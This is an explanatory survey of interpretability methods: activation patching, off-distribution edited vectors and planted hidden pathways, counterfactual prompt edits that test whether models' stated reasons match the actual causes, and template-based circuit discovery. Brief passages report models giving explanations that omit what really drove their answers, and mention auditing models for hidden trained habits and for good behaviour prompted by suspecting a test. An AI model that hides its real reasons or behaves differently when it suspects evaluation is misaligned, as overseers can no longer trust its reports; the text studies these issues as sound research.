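The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. Let y be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of *cansada* and *cansado*, and suppose that it is −4 for the masculine sentence and 4 for the feminine one. The result of a patch then depends on how the model combines the noun with other clues such as the article and adjective:

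| How the clues combine | Masculine text, feminine noun vector | Feminine text, masculine noun vector | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clue adds some evidence | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| One feminine clue is enough | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Every clue must be feminine | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, putting the feminine noun vector into the masculine sentence does not change the prediction, which makes the noun look irrelevant, but putting the masculine vector into the feminine sentence reverses the prediction. A researcher who patches in only one direction could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

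Vig and colleagues found that effects roughly add up for attention heads but not for neurons. In GPT-2 small, changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, but the effects of changing each one separately summed to only 4.0. They also found that changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads had as much effect on gender bias as changing all of them. Editing the input measures only the total effect, so it can't show that a few heads account for so much of it.

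The choice of text pair still matters. "Nurse" and "man" differ in occupation as well as gender, so some of the effect could come from removing the occupation. The Spanish pair *enfermera* and *enfermero* (female and male "nurse") would keep the occupation the same. When a researcher copies a whole vector, this changes the vector by exactly the individual effect for that pair, including any off-target changes.

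### Vectors that the model would never compute

An edited vector can lie outside the range that the model normally produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is inevitable with one common kind of patch, which copies some entries of a vector and leaves the others.

Suppose a vector has two entries, and the natural vectors for some class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one natural vector is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first entry from one and the second entry from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

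$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

so the patched vector is outside the disc. If the natural vectors were spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of patches between random pairs would land outside. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Copying a whole vector avoids this problem, because the new vector comes from a real run.

Grant and colleagues then measured three methods on language models:

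- adding the average difference between two groups
- replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of directions such that swapping two runs' values along some of them changes the output as intended

Grant and colleagues compared the edited vectors with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points must move to match another. All three methods shifted the vectors beyond the baseline for natural vectors. The researchers say this doesn't make the conclusions of studies that use these methods wrong.

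Some shifts are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the vector h by a matrix W, and the edit adds an unnatural component v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. Other shifts are "pernicious" because they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind.

Grant and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a small artificial network. Three units each output zero or a positive number, and a positive total means class A. There are two natural vectors for class A and two for class B, and the edit adds the average difference between the classes to the class B vectors:

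| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit makes the network classify both class B vectors as class A. It does this through unit 1 for the second vector, which natural vectors also activate, but through unit 3 for the first, which no natural vector activates. A researcher who looks only at the output would count both results as evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

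An edit can also seem to work in the contexts a researcher tests but fail in others. In an extended version of the network, the edited vector sometimes leads to a third class, C, in contexts where natural vectors never do.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train DAS to keep its edited vectors close to the average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In an artificial task, this lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They warn that smaller shifts don't rule out hidden pathways.

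Editing activations does not always shift them far. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patching, steering and adding noise in Gemma 3 left vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. The paper describes this as well within the natural range, but about 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997, so an edited vector at 0.991 would be unusual. A better argument in the paper is that edits at several positions in the text shifted vectors by similar amounts, but only those at one position had the effect under study. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though a hidden pathway at that position could still be responsible.

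### Right answers by the wrong route

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits work through a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chose "is" or "are" after openings like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose "he" or "she" after openings like "The king from Paris said that".

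Each pathway contains units that compute

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where x is the input to one of the model's layers and u is a direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b just above the highest value of u · x for any of their prompts. The units therefore stay silent on every prompt, and the model answers as before. An edit can push u · x above the threshold, however. If an edit succeeds, but the answer flips back when the researchers switch the pathway off, the success came by the wrong route.

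The experiments covered 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations, including full patches, average differences and DAS. The first test was whether distance from the natural vectors could identify edits that succeeded by the wrong route. The score is the chance that a random wrong-route success has a larger distance than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Distances based on nearby natural vectors scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task and never above 0.62 on either task.

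On the gender task, edits that changed the answer through the wrong pathway stayed closer to natural vectors than edits that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, natural-looking change can be enough to change the answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger one. Two other measures did better in some settings but were unreliable. The small shifts in Gemma 3 are therefore only weakly reassuring.

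A test further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen rerun the edited model while keeping each later neuron within the range that it has in natural runs with the same answer. Let M be the lead of the chosen answer over the alternative after the edit, M′ its lead in the restricted run, and M₀ the typical lead in natural runs. The score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; M - M')}{M_0}$$

If the lead falls from 4 to 1 and the typical lead in a natural run is 3, the score is 1. The edit then depended on unusual activity for a lead of 3, as much as a natural run typically has in total.

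This score identified wrong-route successes with values of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the values fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also compares combinations of neurons raised most of these values to between 0.73 and 0.85, but it did no better than chance on the gender task in Qwen.

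DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways because it searches for whatever changes the output. On the gender task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes depended mostly on those pathways. Its success rate is therefore poor evidence that it has found the mechanism the model normally uses. A penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share to below 5%, but Liu and Chen tried the penalty only on GPT-2.

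They also looked for the problem in the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful edits of the standard kinds relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range, and no full patches did. They then ran a restricted form of DAS that had to avoid both the direction ordinary DAS finds and the main direction in which the vectors vary. None of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B relied on such neurons. In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task did.

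All the suspicious cases in Qwen came from edits at the last word of the prompt, and full patches at that position showed none. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm that the model never uses these routes on natural inputs. Later layers may also be affected by the restriction in ways that distort the score.

The good results for the original GPT-2 and Pythia models don't rule out that edits in those models depend on unnatural combinations of neuron activations. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught at least 80% of the edits that succeeded through the wrong pathway when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural.

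The natural ranges came from templated prompts. The gender prompts combine 20 pairs of nouns with 20 places and 12 verbs, so activity outside their range may be common in ordinary text. Some of Qwen's suspicious cases might fall within a range measured on a large corpus.

### From one vector to the whole sentence

If two versions of a sentence have the same number of tokens, replacing one with the other is the same as patching the starting vectors of the changed words. The model then computes everything else from those vectors. A patch in a later layer overrides part of that computation, which lets the researcher isolate one vector, but the patched vector may conflict with the rest of the model's activations.

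Putting the vector for *programadora* into the masculine sentence creates such a conflict. The vector comes from a natural text, but the vectors for *El* and *talentoso* still encode the masculine. The nearest text would be *El programadora talentoso*, which is ungrammatical. The prediction may partly reflect this conflict. The clean results for full patches don't rule this out, since the conflict could easily produce an unusual combination of neuron activations that are each within their normal range.

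Replacing the vectors for the article and adjective as well reduces the conflict, but the researcher can no longer tell which of the three words mattered. If the researcher replaces the vectors for every word at one layer, the later layers compute exactly what they would for the feminine sentence. This removes the conflict but makes the indirect effect equal to the total effect, so the researcher learns no more than they would have by editing the text.

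Input edits can also produce unusual internal states, as the sentence about the man giving birth may do. But the model still computes every vector from the sentence, so the result correctly describes how it processes that sentence. If an activation edit creates a vector that no sentence would produce, the result may not describe how the model processes any sentence.

Researchers can reduce the risk by patching between realistic texts and adding controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patched between versions of 512 real science questions that differed in the terms for getting help. The study chose the layers beforehand using separate questions and patched in both directions. As controls, it replaced vectors with themselves, which should change nothing, and made random changes of the same size.

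Random changes are a weak control for a natural pair because they can easily produce vectors unlike any the model computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states as a control. For the Spanish sentence, a researcher could copy the vector for *programador* from a paraphrase that keeps the masculine form. If that patch made *cansada* almost as likely as the patch from the feminine sentence did, gender would not explain the effect.

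## Testing claims about internals with edits to real prompts

A language model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong, and so may an explanation from a tool that reads the model's activations. Editing the prompt can test either explanation. For example, if a model chose a job candidate for her skills, changing her gender in the prompt should not change the choice.

### Stated reasons and actual effects

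In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations usually cited skills, personality or age, and never gender.

To measure such mismatches, they compare two numbers for each concept in a question. One is the concept's causal effect, which is how much the model's answers change when the concept does:

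$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{c'} \text{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to c'}) \,\big\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the original question, Y is the answer, and the sum runs over the k alternative values c′ of the concept C. An effect of 0 means the answers stay the same. The nurse swap has an effect of about 0.42.

The other number is the share of the model's explanations that give the concept as a reason. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts, so it is high when the model mostly cites the concepts that matter most.

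Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, which contains medical licensing questions. GPT-4o identified the concepts and rewrote the questions, and each model answered every version 50 times. The average scores were:

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medicine | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

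The ranking of the models is uncertain. On the bias questions, the 90% intervals for GPT-3.5 (0.42 to 1.00) and GPT-4o (0.24 to 0.86) overlap. All three models scored 0.95 on the five bias questions that had a clear answer in the text, such as who stayed in the car, which suggests that the method can recognise accurate explanations as well as misleading ones.

One medical question describes a young woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice. When GPT-4o removed the statement that she was alert and oriented, Claude's usual recommendation changed from cognitive behavioural therapy to inpatient psychiatric care. Removing it had an effect of 0.32, but Claude never cited her mental state. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

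The score can be misleading because it depends only on the relative sizes of the effects. In another example, the question is whether a wheelchair user typing on a laptop or a jogger writing in a notebook is productive. GPT-4o cited these activities every time, although changing them barely affected its answers (0.03). The other concepts had similarly small effects (0.02 and 0.03), yet GPT-4o scored 0.80.

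Deleting a statement may also fail to remove the information it conveys. Removing the word "anorexic" had little effect on the models' answers, perhaps because the patient's refusal to eat already implied an eating disorder. The models' vectors may well have encoded the disorder with or without the word.

Both numbers measure behaviour, since a model's explanation is part of its output. Matton and colleagues do not examine the models' internals, so their results show that gender influenced GPT-3.5's choice but not how the model represented gender.

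### Finding the causes of unexpected behaviour

Matton and colleagues started from benchmark questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from unexpected behaviour in response to real prompts and then look for the cause. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each prompt. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
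2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. The model under study writes new responses to each edited prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same question to all of them.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the evaluation data, the researchers average five scores out of 10 and keep investigations that reach at least 8.

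The judge works separately from the investigator, but both are Opus 4.6, so they may make the same mistakes. This matters less because Karvonen and colleagues don't assume the explanations are correct and base their evaluation only on measured changes in behaviour.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and the investigator tried several edits:

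| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Rename only `min`, as `offset` | 7% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |

The parameter names cause most of the errors. The edits that have little effect show that Gemma's mistake doesn't disappear with just any change to the prompt. They serve a similar purpose to the paraphrase baseline of Yang and colleagues.

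The results of an edit can also contradict a model's visible reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4.

### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used these measurements to test tools that describe a model's activations. They turned each investigation into up to four claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these two thresholds reduces mislabelling, since with 30 responses per prompt the standard error of a difference can reach 13 points.

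For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims. The researchers removed a claim if its cause was vague, the edit's result did not reproduce, or the edit changed several things at once. They also balanced the numbers of true and false claims, which left 1,294.

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five queries to one of three tools:

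- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active at a token, with a description of each

The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The scores below are the chance of rating a random true claim as more probable than a random false one (0.5 for guessing):

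| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also failed to help when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, allowed more queries, or used all 4,433 claims.

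The tools usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found the causal link stated explicitly for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions changed the score by only 0.001, so nearly everything useful in them was already in the transcript.

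Some descriptions misled the predictor. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

Like probes, each tool reads activations from only one version of the prompt, and those activations are weak evidence about what the model would do with another version.

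The predictor was not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching, or to comparing a model's vectors for two versions of a prompt.

In a blog summary, Karvonen and colleagues give further reasons not to generalise too far. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and an edit could always reveal the cause. Companies such as Anthropic often use these tools when edits can't reveal the cause, for example to learn whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. One of the researchers adds, in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that editing prompts is a poor way to answer that question when the stakes are high, because it is hard to write a realistic scenario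 in which a model could kill someone.

The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden habit and an auditor had to find it. Such training often leaves unusual content in the activations that is absent from the prompt, and an auditor can find it without working out which part of an ordinary prompt caused a response. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence", which seems fair.

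They also trained models to judge such claims about their own behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B did about as well as Opus 4.8. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same 23,944 examples, predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. So Qwen's success isn't evidence that it can use information about its internals that an outside observer lacks.

### Holding the response fixed

Comparing a model's activations across two sampled responses is difficult because the responses soon differ in almost every word. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this by running the model on two versions of a prompt, each followed by the same previously generated response. They then compare the model's next-token probabilities at every point.

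The prompts contain real online posts about personal conflicts and ask whether the poster is in the wrong. One version adds a sentence in which the user suggests that the poster is in the wrong. This suggestion lowered accuracy, measured against other readers' verdicts, from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models often didn't mention the suggestion. In 500 responses from each model, a keyword search followed by manual checks found 4 acknowledgements from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek, though the search may have missed some.

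To find where the suggestion acts, Im and colleagues trained a small network to make the model's predictions for one prompt match those for the other. The network adds a vector to each token's activation in a middle layer. Many of the most important additions were at spaces, line breaks, punctuation and the words of the final question, rather than at words that seem central to the reasoning.

They then tested these positions in the original model by patching in vectors from the other run. The measure is how much of the difference between the two sets of predictions disappears:

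$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{average KL after the patch}}{\text{average KL before the patch}}$$

Patching only the whitespace tokens recovered 11.4% in Gemma, and patching only the question recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the question and the filler tokens together recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as from patching the same number of random tokens.

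A recovery of 16.2% doesn't mean that the predictions moved 16.2% of the way to their targets. For small differences, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. If a patch moves every prediction a fraction f of the way, then

$$\text{recovery} \approx 1 - (1 - f)^2$$

so 16.2% corresponds to moving about 8% of the way, and 19.3% to about 10%. Alternatively, the patch may have moved a few predictions most of the way and left the others unchanged. The average can't distinguish these cases.

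Partial recovery also doesn't show that the remaining 80% or so of the effect passes through other tokens. Patching some positions may do little if the model's output changes only when most of them carry the same information, as with the clues to gender in the Spanish sentence.

Fixing the response also excludes part of the suggestion's influence. In normal use, the suggestion might change the first sentence of a response, which might then change the verdict. Here both runs contain the same first sentence, so the percentages are shares of only the remaining influence.

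The comparison with random tokens is good evidence that the vectors at these positions carry information the model uses, but that information isn't necessarily the user's opinion. The other prompt has no sentence in place of the suggestion, so the vectors may also reflect the extra sentence or its conversational tone. A neutral sentence of similar length or the opposite opinion would be a better control. The researchers studied only this suggestion, so the results may not hold for others.

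Im and colleagues argue that activations can reveal influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out, and contrast this with the CHIVE result. The two findings are compatible because patching changes the activations, whereas the CHIVE test allowed only reading them.

### Measuring the representations themselves

The outcome in the patching experiment is still behaviour, because Im and colleagues change internal vectors but score the model's predictions. Their design could easily measure an effect on representations, however. Every token in the fixed response y has a counterpart in the other run, as do the tokens of the question that follows the suggestion. A researcher can therefore subtract the vectors at position j:

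$$\Delta_j = h_j(\text{prompt with suggestion},\, y) - h_j(\text{prompt without it},\, y)$$

This is the individual treatment effect of the suggestion on one token's representation. Averaging this effect over many posts at a position they all share, such as the end of the question, would estimate the average treatment effect (ATE).

Im and colleagues trained a version of their small network to reproduce the other run's vectors instead of its predictions. This version matched the vectors better than the original did, but the predictions worse. For DeepSeek, recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4%. Gemma's predictions could end up further from their targets than with no change. An accurate description of how a vector changes can therefore miss much of what affects the output.

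Matton and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude, whose activations are not public, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose representations can be measured. Llama scored 0.81 on the bias questions. To see how swapping gender changes its representations, one could run it on the original and swapped questions and record its vectors just before the response. Paraphrases of the questions would serve as the baseline.

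CHIVE's edited prompts could serve the same purpose for open models such as Gemma, but each investigation typically concerns a different cause. The `randomNum` case provides only an individual effect, and estimating an average would require many functions with misleading parameter names. Pooling all the true claims wouldn't help, because they involve unrelated causes and include only edits that changed behaviour by at least 50 points.

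For a set of such functions, a researcher could keep the text of an explanation the same up to the point where Gemma outputs the range, then compare the vectors at that point under the original and neutral names. Renaming the parameters `upper` and `lower` would be a useful control because it also changes the words but leaves much of the error in place. Patching the vectors from the neutral version into the original run would then test whether those vectors cause Gemma to output the correct range.

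## The trade-off between natural inputs and experimental control

To measure how grammatical number affects a model's vectors, a researcher can edit thousands of newspaper sentences or fill the blank in a frame such as "The ___ near the senators" with *author* and *authors*. The newspaper sentences are closer to the text that models usually process, but the frame makes it much easier to know exactly what changed. The better choice depends on the question and on how much error each method is likely to introduce.

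### What control buys

*BLiMP* uses a program to generate sentences from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, each annotated for grammar and meaning. A template fixes the order of the phrases, and the program picks words that fit together, producing pairs like "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The sentences in a pair differ in at most one vocabulary item. Twenty people judged five pairs of each of the 67 types, and the majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

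*BLiMP* considers starting from real text, but finds that this limits what can be tested. Changing verbs in Wikipedia sentences works for agreement but for few other phenomena. Translating sentences into another language and back produces many kinds of error, but nobody can control which ones or how many.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, needed pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. *BLiMP* has none, so they adapted an older test collection called SyntaxGym. From each of its items they kept the two grammatical versions and cut them off before the verb:

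*The author near the senators* (next word: *is*)

*The authors near the senators* (next word: *are*)

SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, which is too few for training and testing a method. Arora and colleagues therefore treated each part of the sentence as a slot and recombined the fillers from different items. They removed by hand any fillers that led to doubtful sentences. This gave them 29 tasks, each with 400 pairs for training and 100 for testing.

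The program chooses "near the senators" without regard to the subject's number, so the context can't be a confounder as it can in real text, where singular and plural subjects may occur with different topics. If the singular and plural subjects are also forms of the same nouns, even the naive estimator gives the right average effect for these sentences.

Fixed slots also make it clear which vectors to compare, a choice that is hard to make for rewritten reviews. Arora and colleagues use the vectors at the last token of each slot.

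The uniform pairs let them compare seven ways of finding a direction for a grammatical property. They swapped the two sentences' values along each direction and measured the change in the log odds of the two possible next words. For each method, they took the best score from any slot at each layer and averaged these scores over layers. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, distributed alignment search (DAS) scored 9.95, a probe 3.42, the difference between the group averages 2.91 and a random direction 0.01. But DAS can also make a model produce arbitrary outputs, and after an adjustment for this, the probe scored 3.79, the difference between averages 2.85 and DAS 2.48.

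Templates usually reduce noise as well, since the effect of a property tends to vary less across similar sentences. The standard error of the average effect is the standard deviation of the individual effects divided by the square root of the number of pairs. If the standard deviation is three times as large in natural text, a researcher needs nine times as many pairs for the same precision.

For rare constructions, templates may be the only practical option. If a construction occurs once in 20,000 sentences, collecting 1,000 examples means searching about 20 million sentences. *UrBLiMP*, for example, needed separate search patterns for each type of pair to find candidates in its Urdu corpus.

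The most obvious drawback of templates is that they produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" in *BLiMP*. *BLiMP* argues that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the oddity can't explain a difference between them. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) makes a similar argument for sentences that share a message, however improbable that message is. The argument extends to vectors if implausibility shifts both versions by the same amount, but not if the model processes grammatical number differently in strange sentences, because the average difference then describes only those sentences.

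### One task, several circuits

Some of the best evidence that templates matter comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and the connections between them that can largely reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers typically score each connection by how much it contributes when the input changes, for example from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table". They then keep the highest-scoring ones.

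In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested whether different templates for the same task lead to the same circuit. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts drawn from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks.

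In one case, researchers used one sentence to find a circuit that was supposed to promote plural verbs. When they patched that circuit on a different sentence, the model favoured singular verbs instead. They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the same task in endless ways.

Training sparse models, in which most weights are zero, makes circuits smaller but did not solve the problem. The circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may only mean that each component was used for more tasks.

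Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar result with a method that needs no second version of the prompt. They studied how models complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended on smaller changes in wording. The same attention head could also receive different information in different kinds of prompt, so two circuits with the same components may still work differently.

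Mixing templates doesn't necessarily help, because a circuit can look good while combining several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two unrelated tasks. One was addition, and the other was to recall which object was in which box. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

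| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit combines two mechanisms. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the boxes circuit. You can't tell this from its scores, which were at least as good as those of each specialised circuit.

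Averaging the effects on a vector over several constructions can hide a mixture in the same way.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple copying task, in which the model reads a series of words, sees the beginning of the series again and has to continue it. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training text, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

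The circuits for common and rare words differed only slightly more than the circuits from repeated runs on words of similar frequency. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a frequency band and 0.366 between bands, where 1 means identical circuits.

To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all the conditions, then added those that appeared in only one frequency band. In the same model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on words from that band and by 0.733 on words from other bands, so they were useful for almost any words. In all but the smallest model, replacing a vector from a prompt in one band with a vector from a prompt in another made the model give the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

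The tests can detect real differences. The researchers trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed that six of the models used different components for each rule. The tests then distinguished the two rules. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results much like those for copying.

This is strong evidence that a difference in connections doesn't establish a difference in mechanism. It applies only partly to the finding about templates, because Makou and colleagues changed the frequency of the words but not the structure of the prompt. The pattern is also different. In GPT-2 small, circuits overlapped substantially within each group of templates and hardly at all between groups, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. The two groups' circuits could still be interchangeable ways of producing the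 same result. The overlap figures can't rule this out, and the single case of a plural circuit that promoted singular verbs is weak evidence against it.

A better test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and see whether it works on another. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of variants, which differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B that recalled the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

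The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 pairs that worked only one way are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. Overlap would also have been a poor guide here, since its median was 0.55 for these pairs and 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways.

Changing the template therefore seems to change the mechanism sometimes, but less often than the overlap between circuits suggests. None of these studies measured how a property changes a model's vectors, and two circuits could change them in much the same way. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an effect found with one template applies to others. The low similarity between templated and natural estimates in Spanish is another reason not to assume this, though the added adjectives may explain part of the difference.

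Rai and colleagues suggest grouping similar examples before looking for circuits. Their automatic grouping mostly separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs, but for the other pairs it was not consistently better than a random split. A researcher using edited sentences could similarly look for clusters among the individual effects before averaging them.

### Three sources of error

An estimate from either kind of text can be wrong because the texts differ from the population of interest, because the edits change something else, or because the sample happens to be unusual. Let ψ_P be the true average effect in the population of interest and ψ_Q the average effect in the population that the texts come from. Then

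$$\hat\psi - \psi_P = \underbrace{(\psi_Q - \psi_P)}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{b}_{\text{off-target changes}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

where b is the average effect of everything that the edits change by mistake. If the n pairs are independent and the measured individual effects have standard deviation s, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$\sqrt{(\psi_Q - \psi_P + b)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

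For vectors, the squares become squared lengths. Only the last term shrinks as the researcher adds pairs.

Méloux and colleagues make a related distinction for circuits, between variation caused by drawing a different sample and sensitivity to the researcher's choices, such as how to construct the second version of each input.

Suppose that changing the number of a noun changes some measurement by 2.0 on average in ordinary text, but by 2.5 in one templated construction. Suppose also that edits to corpus sentences add a bias of 0.2, while the templates have no such bias. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the errors are:

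| | Edited corpus sentences | Templated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with ordinary text | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bias from off-target changes | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spread of individual effects | 3 | 1 |
| Typical error for ordinary text | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Typical error for the templated construction | 0.31 | 0.03 |

For ordinary text, the corpus sentences have an error of √(0.2² + 3²/1000) ≈ 0.22, and the templates have an error of √(0.5² + 1²/1000) ≈ 0.50. The corpus sentences have the smaller error despite their imperfect edits and much greater spread.

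The ranking reverses if the researcher is interested only in the templated construction. The templates then have no mismatch, so their only error is the sampling noise, 0.03. The corpus sentences still give an estimate of about 2.2, but the correct answer is now 2.5, which gives an error of 0.31. If the edits had a bias of −0.2 instead, the error for the corpus sentences would be 0.71.

With fewer than about 38 pairs of each kind, the templates would give a better estimate even for ordinary text, because noise would dominate the natural estimate. Some hand-written datasets are this small, such as *BLiMP-RO*, which has about ten pairs for each construction.

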